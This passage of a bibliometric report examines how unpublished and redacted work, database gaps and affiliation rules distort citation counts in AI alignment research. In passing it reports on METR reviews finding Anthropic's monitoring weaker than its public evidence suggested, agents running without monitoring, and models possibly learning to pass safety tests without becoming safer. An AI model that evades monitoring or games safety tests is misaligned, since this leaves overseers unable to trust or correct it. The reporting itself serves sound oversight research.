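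Delaying publication reduces citation counts less than any other kind of secrecy. Suppose a company's paper collects 20 citations every six months after release. Two years after the paper is finished, it has 80 citations if the company released it immediately and 60 if the company held it for six months. After ten years the figures are 400 and 380. The loss is much larger if another group publishes the same idea during the delay and gets most of the citations.

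A citation database can't correct for this, because it records when a paper appeared, not when the research was finished. It is also unclear how many alignment papers DeepMind's rule affects. A paper on a new way to train a language model could easily count as strategic, but one on the theory of human oversight probably wouldn't.

### Reports with passages removed

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and describes the evidence, but the public versions omit some material. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one (METR, 2026).

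Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. It also covers "Model 2", a model Anthropic had not released that was slightly more capable overall than the company's best public model at the time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using the report's internal version. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

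Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Readers who had only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. They could learn this two months later because Anthropic let METR publish the review.

The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly described the speedup as significant but not yet a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one indicator.

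The central estimates agree, so the public wording wasn't false, but it left out uncertainty that mattered for the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Evidence for a few outsiders

Some research reaches outsiders only through private access. For a review of a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft review of the risk report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such an internal critique of a safety case is alignment research by most definitions. A researcher who learned about the draft from METR's review could cite that review, but the citation would go to METR rather than the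 team that wrote the draft.

METR's access has since grown. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

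Redactions seem to have mattered less earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and except where the report notes otherwise, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because the earlier exercise was about AI agents acting against their developers, while the later one was about how quickly Anthropic improves its models, which is much closer to a trade secret. The heavy redactions in November are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic hides most of its alignment research.

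Like other readers, a House of Commons committee has so far been unable to obtain the full assessment. Its chair asked Anthropic for it in November 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in the chair's reply of the same day and under the same title, argued that commercial sensitivity justifies not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He set a deadline of 11 December.

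### Results that MIRI kept private

MIRI is the best-known alignment organisation to have made secrecy its default. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its director, announced that most new results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that some results could help others build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to think without having to consider whether each idea was safe to share or spend time explaining it to outsiders.

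Two years later, MIRI announced that the research behind this policy had made too little progress. Its leaders were no longer hopeful enough about the approach to keep it as their main effort. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities.

MIRI is unusual because it told the public how its private research had gone. Its account suggests that citation counts did not miss a great success by leaving this work out, but outsiders can't check that judgment. Another group might have found a use for results that MIRI considered a dead end, or avoided spending years on the same approach by learning why it failed.

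### Why nobody can estimate the total

Researchers can measure how well a database covers Alignment Forum posts by drawing a random sample from the forum's full list, looking up each post and calculating the share with a record. The result may be rough, but outsiders can't do even this for unpublished research because they have no full list to sample from.

Statistical methods for estimating missing items don't solve this. One common method compares two independent lists. If one has 300 papers, the other has 200 and they share 100, then the second list found a third of the first. Assuming that it also found a third of everything, the total is

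300 × 200 / 100 = 600

This method works only if every paper has some chance of being on each list. An internal memo has no chance of being on either, so the estimate would be 600 whether the companies had ten unpublished results or ten thousand.

### What the indirect signs can show

Staff numbers could help estimate how much research goes unpublished. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from three AI companies, or about 31 a year. If the companies had 100 full-time safety researchers between them, an estimate of their unpublished work would depend almost entirely on how much research each person is assumed to produce.

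| Assumed output | Expected results a year | Implied unpublished results |
|---|---|---|
| One result per researcher each year | 100 | 69 |
| One per two researchers | 50 | 19 |
| One per three researchers | 33 | 2 |

All three assumptions are reasonable, and the figure of 100 researchers is only an illustration. Many safety staff also test models before release or run monitoring systems, work that may never produce anything like a paper. Staff numbers can show that a company has enough people to do more research than it publishes, but not that it has done so.

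Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by looking at incentives. For each research area, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They named three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect the incentives to grow much: deliberately building small examples of misaligned models, safety among several interacting AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They left the control of untrusted AI systems out of this group, although it had no papers. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* had a long appendix on monitoring and restricting the AI systems that its staff use. The appendix is consistent with companies working on what they need, but it can't show how much of this work existed in 2024.

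Later disclosures are stronger evidence, because they reveal particular things that outsiders had not known. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several from the August document, including that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Thezvi thinks Anthropic revealed much that it could have left out, provided it didn't silently omit the worst. Disclosures therefore give only a minimum count of problems. A company that discloses ten may have had ten or fifty, and it may look worse than one that had fifty and disclosed none.

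Former employees can describe work that a company would not have disclosed, and the reporting on DeepMind's publication rules relied partly on former staff. But each of them saw only part of the organisation, and those who speak publicly may be unusually unhappy with it. Many are also bound by confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. Silence from former staff is therefore weak evidence that a company has no undisclosed work.

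Released models reveal even less about the research behind them. A tester can find that a new model deceives users less often than the last one, but the cause could be an unpublished alignment method, better data or a published technique applied more carefully. The improvement might not be real either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, such as Model 2, unless the company agrees. Even during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

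### Does hidden work reduce risk?

A company can make its models safer with a method that nobody outside the company knows about. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback, a kind of training that researchers first developed for safety and that also turned out to make chatbots more useful. If OpenAI had used the method without publishing the paper, its models would have improved just as much, but its researchers would have had none of the paper's roughly 13,000 citations.

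Smaller contributions are even easier to miss. Someone presumably noticed that a production run at Anthropic was training on misaligned behaviour. Catching a mistake like that could do more for the safety of a widely used model than a paper with hundreds of citations, but it leaves nothing to cite. If so, citation counts understate the contributions of people who work directly on a company's models, and probably do so most for those whose work is too sensitive to publish.

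The InstructGPT example also supports the opposite reading, that an unpublished technique may protect one company's models while every other company goes without it. If OpenAI had kept InstructGPT secret, other companies would have had to discover the method themselves, and academics could not have spent the following years documenting its weaknesses. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult, so researchers at AI companies mostly learn about their rivals' safety work from public papers, system cards and risk reports. Even those usually lack the detail needed to copy a method.

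Mistakes in unpublished work also go uncorrected for longer. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models could not yet automate research and development, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey was also too small and coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. If Anthropic had kept the whole argument internal, its staff might have continued to rely on that survey.

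METR can find errors in documents that nobody else may read, so research can sometimes be checked from outside without being published. But two and a half evaluators can't replace a research field, and they can't build on a private result in their own published work. Secrecy therefore limits a general theory, which has to reach other researchers to have much effect, more than it limits a repair to one company's model. MIRI's private research was mostly general theory, while much of the safety work inside AI companies consists of repairs to their own models.

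There is little evidence so far that the unpublished fixes have had a large effect. Jurkovic and colleagues, who read examples that were never made public, attributed the low risk mainly to the limited capabilities of Anthropic's current models. Their review was brief and covered only catastrophic risks at one company, so unpublished work may still have prevented many lesser failures. It may also matter more as models become more capable. But nobody can yet quantify its influence, and adding a fixed number of citations to every company researcher's total would credit people for unpublished work whether or not they had done any.

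## Do missing records make impact look more concentrated than it is?

Missing records make impact look more concentrated than it is if the most cited researchers lose a smaller share of their citations than everyone else, and less concentrated if they lose a larger share.

Suppose author i has a share sᵢ of all T citations to alignment research, and a database records a fraction cᵢ of that author's citations, which is the author's coverage rate. The database then has T·sᵢ·cᵢ citations for author i. Dividing by the database's total for all authors j cancels T:

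measured share of author i = sᵢcᵢ / Σ sⱼcⱼ

The denominator is the average coverage rate, with each author weighted by their true share, which equals the fraction of all citations that the database records. An author's measured share is too high if their coverage rate is above this average and too low if it is below. The same holds for a group of authors, such as everyone at AI companies. *National research impact indicators from Mendeley readers* (2015) similarly notes that if Scopus covers computing especially well, countries that are strong in computing tend to look better than they should.

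In this example, five authors, A to E, have 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 citations. The top share below is the share held by whichever author has the highest recorded count.

| What the database records | A | B | C | D | E | Top share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 33.3% | 0.267 |
| 25% for everyone | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33.3% | 0.267 |
| 25% for B and D, who write on forums | 100 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 47.6% | 0.419 |
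| 50% for A only | 50 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 32.0% | 0.224 |

A database that misses three quarters of every author's citations still gives each author the correct share. If it misses three quarters of only B's and D's citations, it records 210 of the 300, so average coverage is 70% and A's share rises from 33.3% to 33.3% × 1 / 0.7 = 47.6%. B is the second most cited author, so missing records can raise the Gini coefficient even when a highly cited author loses citations.

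When only A has poor coverage, A's share drops from 33.3% to 20% and B moves into first place with 32%. The top share can therefore be close to correct even when the wrong person is ranked first.

Missing records sometimes affect two groups equally. Andersen and Nielsen suspected that Web of Science undercounted citations to women more than citations to men, so they compared it with Google Scholar for 1,250 American researchers in five disciplines. They found no systematic gender difference in coverage, so using Web of Science shouldn't distort the split between men and women much in those disciplines.

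### Authors who disappear from the list

Now suppose the database has no citations for B and D. A researcher who started with a list of all five authors would enter zeros for them and get a Gini coefficient of 0.578, more than twice the true value of 0.267. A researcher who took the names from the database would see only A, C and E and get 0.296. That is close to the true value only by luck, since two of the five people and 120 of the 300 citations are missing.

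The two results are linked by a simple rule. If a fraction z of the people on a list have no citations, then

G for the whole list = z + (1 − z) × G for the cited people

Here z is 2/5, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.296 = 0.578.

Most studies omit such authors without reporting it, because they take their list of authors from the database, where the missing names don't appear. To compare their simulations with real science, Louis and Dubova drew 20,000 Scopus articles from each of five fields and added up each author's citations. This is a normal method, but it excludes anyone with no article in Scopus, and the resulting Gini coefficient doesn't show how many such people there are.

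Collecting names from reference lists has a similar effect, because a work that nobody cites never appears in one. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, measured the effect of leaving out uncited articles in Web of Science. When they followed each year's articles forward in time, the Gini coefficient was 0.60 to 0.70 with uncited articles and 0.45 to 0.60 without them. When they worked backwards from reference lists, concentration rose by 4% to 7% between 1980 and 2020 without uncited articles, but fell by 5% to 8% with them.

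The trend reversed because fewer articles now go uncited. Excluding self-citations, 34% of articles published in 1980 were still uncited after ten years, compared with 11% of those published in 2010. When an article gets its first citation, citations become more evenly spread across all articles but less evenly spread across cited articles, because the article enters that group at the bottom.

Entering zeros can also be wrong, because a forum author with a zero in Web of Science may have hundreds of citations elsewhere. The result also depends heavily on who is included in the list. Adding 45 uncited forum users to the five authors would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.267 to 0.927. Anyone who reports a Gini coefficient for alignment research should therefore state who was eligible for the list and how many of them had no citations.

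### The same researchers in different databases

*The illusion of academic visibility* is unusually useful here because it starts from the official staff lists of three law faculties in North Macedonia, so it can identify who is missing from each database. It calculates every Gini coefficient twice, once for staff with citation data and once for all staff, counting those without data as zero.

| Faculty | Database | Staff with data | Gini, those staff | Gini, all staff |
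|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ss. Cyril and Methodius (69 staff) | Google Scholar | 37 | 0.660 | 0.818 |
| | Scopus | 27 | 0.713 | 0.888 |
| | Web of Science | 47 | 0.840 | 0.891 |
| Goce Delcev (21 staff) | Google Scholar | 21 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| | Scopus | 14 | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| | Web of Science | 14 | 0.745 | 0.830 |
| South East European (21 staff) | Google Scholar | 13 | 0.575 | 0.737 |
| | Scopus | 14 | 0.807 | 0.871 |
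| | Web of Science | 18 | 0.851 | 0.872 |

Citations look more concentrated in Scopus and Web of Science than in Google Scholar at all three faculties, whether staff with missing records are included or left out. But the size of the difference depends on that choice. At Goce Delcev, Google Scholar and Scopus give almost the same result unless the seven people without Scopus data are included. At Ss. Cyril and Methodius, including everyone shrinks the gap between Google Scholar and Web of Science from 0.18 to 0.07, because nearly half the staff had no Google Scholar profile.

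The figures for all staff are probably too high in places, because eighteen people at Ss. Cyril and Methodius had Scopus profiles that the researchers couldn't open, and these count as zeros too. The groups are also small, so the estimates are imprecise. For South East European University in Scopus, the 95% confidence interval around 0.807 runs from 0.306 to 0.859.

The leading researcher at Goce Delcev, who came first in both Google Scholar and Scopus, had 238 of the faculty's 912 citations in Google Scholar (26%) and 43 of its 119 in Scopus (36%). If Google Scholar's counts are taken as complete, Scopus covered 18% of this researcher's citations but only 13% of the faculty's. By the measured-share formula, this difference in coverage accounts for the researcher's larger share in Scopus.

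*Citations and the h index of soil researchers and journals* has a larger sample, of 340 people. It doesn't report Gini coefficients, but its quartiles allow a rough comparison. The researcher at the 75th percentile had 9.8 times as many citations as the one at the 25th in Google Scholar, 11.7 times as many in Scopus and 12.4 times as many in Web of Science. The narrower databases again show more inequality, but only modestly more.

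Adding more kinds of work does not always make citations look more equal. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, compared the citations of preprints with those of journal articles of similar age, subject and average citation count. Preprint citations were more unequal in every category, with a Gini coefficient of 0.88 overall. Authors who were already highly cited in journals had an even larger lead in preprints, perhaps because readers rely more on a familiar name when nobody has reviewed the work.

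Some of that inequality could come from splitting a paper's citations between its preprint and published versions. *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (2022) compared the two. Of the preprints that later appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE*, 82% had no citations, which made preprints look much more unequal than the articles they became. But Miura and Sakata found about the same inequality whether or not a preprint later reached a journal, so splitting probably doesn't explain all of it.

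Selective databases can also miss some of the most cited works. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, looked up 2,515 of the most cited documents from 2006. In the social sciences and humanities, between 8.6% and 28.2% of them were missing from Web of Science and Scopus. Alignment has similar cases, such as the two highly cited Anthropic preprints that neither subscription database includes in its main counts. Gaps like these make the field look less concentrated, as in the last row of the five-author table.

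### Random errors and famous papers

Databases also lose citations through matching errors that have little to do with who the author is. *Evaluation of the citation matching algorithms of CWTS and iFQ* (2015) puts the average loss in Web of Science at 5% to 12%. If each citation independently has a 10% chance of going missing, author A loses about 10 of 100 (give or take 3) and author E about 2 of 20 (give or take 1.3), so their shares hardly change.

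Random losses make impact look more concentrated when most people have only a few citations. Suppose five authors have one citation each, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If a database misses any two of those citations, three authors have one and two have none, and the coefficient rises to 0.4.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, showed the same effect on a large scale. They simulated articles with a fixed pattern of citation chances, in which each article in the top 1% was 64 times as likely to attract a citation as one in the bottom 70%. They then varied only the numbers of articles and citations, to match Web of Science from 1996 to 2014. The Gini coefficient fell as these numbers grew, although the underlying inequality never changed.

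A database with fewer citations per person will tend to give a higher Gini coefficient, even if it misses citations at random. This may explain some of the extra concentration in the law faculties' Web of Science figures, since the 14 people from Goce Delcev had only 91 citations between them.

Kim and colleagues correct for this by randomly sampling the larger dataset down to the same numbers of articles and citations as the smaller one, then comparing the two. After this correction, most of the apparent fall in inequality in Web of Science disappeared. Nielsen and Andersen studied the share of citations going to the top 1% of authors from 2000 to 2015. As a related check, they resampled each year to the number of authors in 2000. They also repeated the analysis with a fixed set of journals, to make sure that the database's growth hadn't produced the trend.

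Measures based only on the most-cited articles are less sensitive to this problem. Kim and colleagues found little bias in the percentage of articles that account for the first 20% of citations, except in the humanities, where articles averaged just 0.24 citations within two years. Such measures are therefore safer than the Gini coefficient for comparing databases when alignment researchers have few recorded citations.

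Another weakness of the top share is that a handful of papers can determine it. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that the top 1% of the conference's 1,046 papers, about ten, had 27% of the citations. Citations can be even more concentrated within one career. Frahm and Shepelyansky found 658 cited works by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun in Google Scholar, and the top 1%, six or seven works, had 54% of his 495,413 citations.

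An author's coverage rate can therefore depend mostly on whether a database has good records for a few famous papers. If 60 of A's 100 citations are to one paper and the database has no record of it, A falls to 40 citations. The top share is still 33.3%, since B now has 80 of 240 citations, but A drops from first place to a tie for third. The InstructGPT paper, for example, is missing from Strauss and colleagues' data.

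Some researchers remove extremely cited papers from their analysis. Kim and colleagues left out one such article, and *Statistics in everyone's backyard* (2021) shows that removing four papers brings one leading statistics journal much closer to its rivals. Removing such papers helps show what is typical, but it can't be used to measure concentration, because those papers account for much of the concentration.

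### Citations from works without records

Authors lose citations on both the cited side and the citing side, and the coverage rate combines the two:

coverage rate = share of the author's citations that go to recorded works × share of those that come from works whose references the database counts

B's rate of 25% could mean that half of B's citations go to recorded works, and that half of those come from works whose references the database counts. Adding records for all of B's and D's posts would then raise their coverage only to 50%, if half of the citations still came from works whose references it doesn't count. The top share would fall from 47.6% to 41.7% and the Gini coefficient from 0.419 to 0.333, both still well above their true values.

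A database can miss many citations when its records of the citing works are missing or incomplete. *Citation Counting, Citation Ranking, and h-Index of Human-Computer Interaction Researchers* (2008) compared 7,439 citations in Scopus and Web of Science. Scopus had 93% of them and Web of Science 54%, mainly because Scopus covered more than twice as many of the conference proceedings that the citations came from. Sometimes the citing work has a record but no reference list. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) found that missing reference lists accounted for 107 million of the 116 million citation links that were in Scopus but not in Crossref.

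Covering more citing works could make citations look more concentrated. Stahlschmidt and Stephen (2021), in *From indexation policies through citation networks to normalized citation impacts*, studied 4.3 million publications shared by Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions, along with publications that appeared in only one of them. The latter cited the shared publications much more than they cited each other, and the shared publications rarely cited them back. Indexing them therefore mostly adds citations to works that all three databases already have.

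The extra citations don't benefit everyone equally, either. Stahlschmidt and Stephen also compared the scores of 41,848 German articles that were in all three databases, after adjusting for each database's average. About 70% of the articles from businesses and from the Fraunhofer Society, which does applied research, scored higher in Scopus than in Web of Science, compared with around 60% for other sectors. Both databases included these articles, so the difference came from the other works each database covers.

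These studies don't include forum posts, which could have different citation patterns. Counting references in posts would increase AI companies' share of citations if posts mostly cite the companies' well-known papers, or forum authors' share if posts mostly cite other posts and those posts have records too. A researcher might also ignore citations from posts because they are so easy to manufacture. In that case, they don't belong in the true total, and leaving them out isn't a gap in coverage.

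### What a correction requires

Correcting a concentration figure means dividing each author's recorded citations by their coverage rate and then recalculating the shares. B's 20 recorded citations become 20 / 0.25 = 80, and D's 10 become 40, which restores the original list.

When coverage is low, the result depends heavily on the estimated rate. If a researcher put B's and D's coverage at 15% instead of 25%, B would appear to have 133 citations and replace A as the most cited author. At 35%, B would appear to have 57 and A's share would be 37.6%. For an author with no recorded citations, the calculation requires dividing zero by zero, so a researcher has to get that author's citation count from another source.

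Applying a single coverage rate to the whole field wouldn't correct for missing records, because everyone's share would stay the same. Coverage can differ widely between researchers. In an older comparison on Anne-Wil Harzing's website, *Google Scholar versus ISI and Scopus general search*, a computer scientist had 7.5 times as many citations in Google Scholar as in Web of Science (listed there as ISI), while a mathematician had only 1% to 3% more. Some alignment researchers publish like the computer scientist and others like the mathematician.

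The coverage rates also have to measure the share of citations recorded, rather than the share of works. If someone has written nine forum posts and one conference paper, a database might include only the paper, but if the paper attracted 90% of their citations, the database could still have most of their citations. So a correction for alignment research needs a list of authors that doesn't come from the database, separate coverage rates for authors who publish in different places, and individual checks of the most cited papers.

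The overall coverage rate alone is enough to set limits on A's true share of citations. In the forum example, the database records 70% of all citations, and A has 47.6% of those, or 33.3% of the true total. A's true share is therefore at least 33.3%, and it would be 63.3% if every missing citation belonged to A. With 95% overall coverage, the same measured share would put the true share between 45% and 50%, so raising coverage can reduce the uncertainty more than refining the correction.

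## Do the gaps favour academics, company researchers or independents?

The gaps favour academics over independent researchers, and the evidence is fairly good. They probably also favour academics over company researchers, but not by enough to remove the companies' lead in citations. They may favour company researchers over independents, though the evidence is weak.

Nobody seems to have published coverage rates for alignment researchers by type of employer. Most of the evidence shows which works or authors a study left out, but not how many citations they had. Guesses based on these omissions can be wrong, as Andersen and Nielsen's comparison of women and men showed.

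Independents include staff at nonprofits such as Redwood Research as well as people with no employer. If they are a small group, a serious gap in their coverage could be hard to notice in the figures for academics and company researchers. The true shares and coverage rates in this example are invented.

| Group | True share of citations | Coverage rate | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 50% | 80% | 51.9% |
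| Company researchers | 40% | 80% | 41.6% |
| Independents | 10% | 50% | 6.5% |

Independents lose about a third of their share, while academics and company researchers each gain less than two percentage points. A study comparing only academics with company researchers would get the right ratio between them, even though the data badly underrepresent independents.

### Academics and company researchers

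Academics and company researchers both write conference papers and post on arXiv, but companies also publish research on their own websites, where databases often miss it. This gap works against the companies, but they stayed well ahead in the comparison by Strauss and colleagues even without Anthropic's papers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) uses Scopus to study about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those that acknowledged company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with no recorded funding.

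These figures measure funding, not employment. A university paper counts as company-funded if it acknowledges a Google grant, while a paper by Google's own staff may list no funder and be counted as unfunded. Gnewuch and colleagues also couldn't match NeurIPS in their Scopus data, so they replaced it with another conference. The share of papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and they suggest companies may be moving to their own publishing channels. If so, Scopus may be missing a growing share of company research.

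Rankings of individual organisations are less stable. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published two, in *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. An article is "highly cited" if it is among the 10% most cited from its year.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| Most articles | Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the leaders | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford |
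| Most highly cited articles | Google, then Stanford and MIT | Carnegie Mellon |

Google led on highly cited articles in the earlier version but not in the later one. The two versions share five of their six years, so the research itself is unlikely to have changed that much. Updates to the data could easily have reordered organisations with similar totals.

ETO's rankings also reveal little about alignment in particular. A machine-learning model selected the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and the prominent topics included data poisoning and algorithmic fairness. An alignment researcher's papers would be a tiny part of the 45,000 articles. A researcher with no employer can't appear in a ranking of organisations.

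Databases also differ in what they count as part of an organisation. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) traces differences in publication counts partly to missing affiliations and partly to how each database defines an institution. Scopus uses its own institution profiles, while OpenAlex uses the relationships in the ROR registry, so a hospital or shared research centre can count towards a university in one database but not the other. Alignment research has many such cases, including research centres within universities and AI groups that Google has merged or renamed.

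There is good evidence that databases miss some prominent company research, and some evidence that these omissions change the companies' combined share only slightly. Neither result comes from a study of alignment research alone.

### One set of papers, two rankings

The rule for crediting an organisation can matter more than the database. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS.

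The researchers then searched the papers' full texts for safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. They ranked the organisations in two ways.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation only | MATS, 48 | Mila, 46 | Google DeepMind, 42 |
| Any author's affiliation | Google DeepMind, 107 | OpenAI, 74 | Anthropic, 51 |

Companies take all three top places when organisations get credit for every paper their staff appear on, but a training programme and a university-linked institute in Montreal come first when only the organisation leading a paper gets credit. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 papers, but the company gets credit for leading only 42. Company researchers often mentor or co-write papers that other people lead.

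Under the lead rule, a company counts as the lead organisation only if its authors led the paper, but a fellowship programme such as MATS can count even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The researchers also admit that they were more generous to Mila, which got credit for some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. MATS and Mila are at most six papers ahead of Google DeepMind, so these choices could have put them ahead.

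Both rankings leave out most of the field. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed connection to anyone on the list. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had one, but by 2026 only 150 of the 954 whose text the researchers could retrieve did. Most of the growth at these conferences came from people outside the listed organisations, many of whom are presumably academics. The rankings therefore can't show whether universities as a whole are ahead of companies. They also count papers, not citations.

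In a co-authorship study from the same year, elite universities had the highest "eigenvector centrality", a score that is high for institutions that collaborate with other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers per institution. The study covered 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Social science doctoral students chose the papers by hand, using reading lists, forums and Google Scholar.

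A company can score low and still be very influential. If it publishes 20 papers written only by its own staff, it gains no connections to other institutions, even if thousands of people cite those papers. The students chose co-authorship over citations because they couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a field full of posts and preprints.

A commenter objected that the 200 papers left out much of the work from fellowship programmes. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and the commenter guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list the university where they study. The students accepted that this could have made universities look more central than they are. They planned to check this, so their result is provisional.

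### Where independents disappear

Conferences cover some alignment topics much better than others. The count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers includes 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 9 on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are working against their developers. It includes 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. A ranking of AI control or model organisms researchers based on these conferences would therefore include very few people.

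The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the language model assigned each paper to only one topic. It could have put a control paper under "monitoring", which has 53 papers, or a model organisms paper under "scheming and deception", which has 34. But even if all of those papers were about control or model organisms, the total would be 101, or about 4% of the safety papers. Companies also work on these topics, so the gap affects them as well as independents.

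Requiring a minimum number of papers per author can exclude many more people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It excludes arXiv preprints, partly because they lack peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice. The papers have 20,690 authors, but the author network includes only the 4,564 with at least two papers.

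The filter removed 78% of all authors and 87% of those who had written only about safety. It would exclude an independent researcher with one conference paper and 50 forum posts, while a professor who is listed as a co-author on students' papers would easily qualify. The filter has a technical justification, since a network full of one-time authors is too sparse to analyse, but it makes the study a poor guide to who works in the field.

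The same study found that the 1% of authors with the most connections were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the overall shape of the network. These percentages measure who connects the two fields, not citation impact.

Some studies have no category for independents. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 conference papers because databases had missing papers and incomplete affiliations. They sorted every institution into academia or industry. They counted institutions found in ROR as industry only if they were listed there as companies, so nonprofits and government laboratories counted as academic. An author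 who wrote "independent researcher" would have had to go into one of the two groups.

Researchers who try to fill gaps by hand may also help companies more than independents. Strauss and colleagues, for example, added company web pages but not forum posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* adds preprints from the websites of 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers identified through earlier surveys. An independent would probably need to be well known already to benefit.

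Academics can also post to arXiv more easily because they usually know someone who can endorse them, and arXiv discourages newcomers from emailing large numbers of strangers to ask. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says the January 2026 endorsement rule is meant to limit fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

Databases probably record a larger share of academics' works than of independents'. The evidence that they also record a larger share of academics' citations is weaker, because an independent's most cited work may well be an arXiv paper that OpenAlex and Google Scholar cover. Papers by MATS fellows, for example, average nearly 50 citations each. Coverage could be much poorer for someone who writes mainly theory for the Alignment Forum.

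Comparing companies with independents is even harder. Databases miss companies' website papers and unpublished research, but also independents' forum posts. Companies' famous arXiv papers bring in many of their recorded citations, which is the main reason to expect better coverage of companies in OpenAlex and Google Scholar. That advantage could disappear in Scopus, which doesn't count citations to preprints.

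### Names that don't identify a person

Ranking people instead of organisations avoids some of these problems, but it requires knowing who wrote each work, which pseudonyms make difficult. According to *Policies for Format Requirements*, arXiv accepts no anonymous submissions, and *Author Registration* warns that misrepresenting one's identity can lead to permanent suspension. Neither rule mentions pen names, but a forum author who uses one might reasonably switch to a legal name for a paper.

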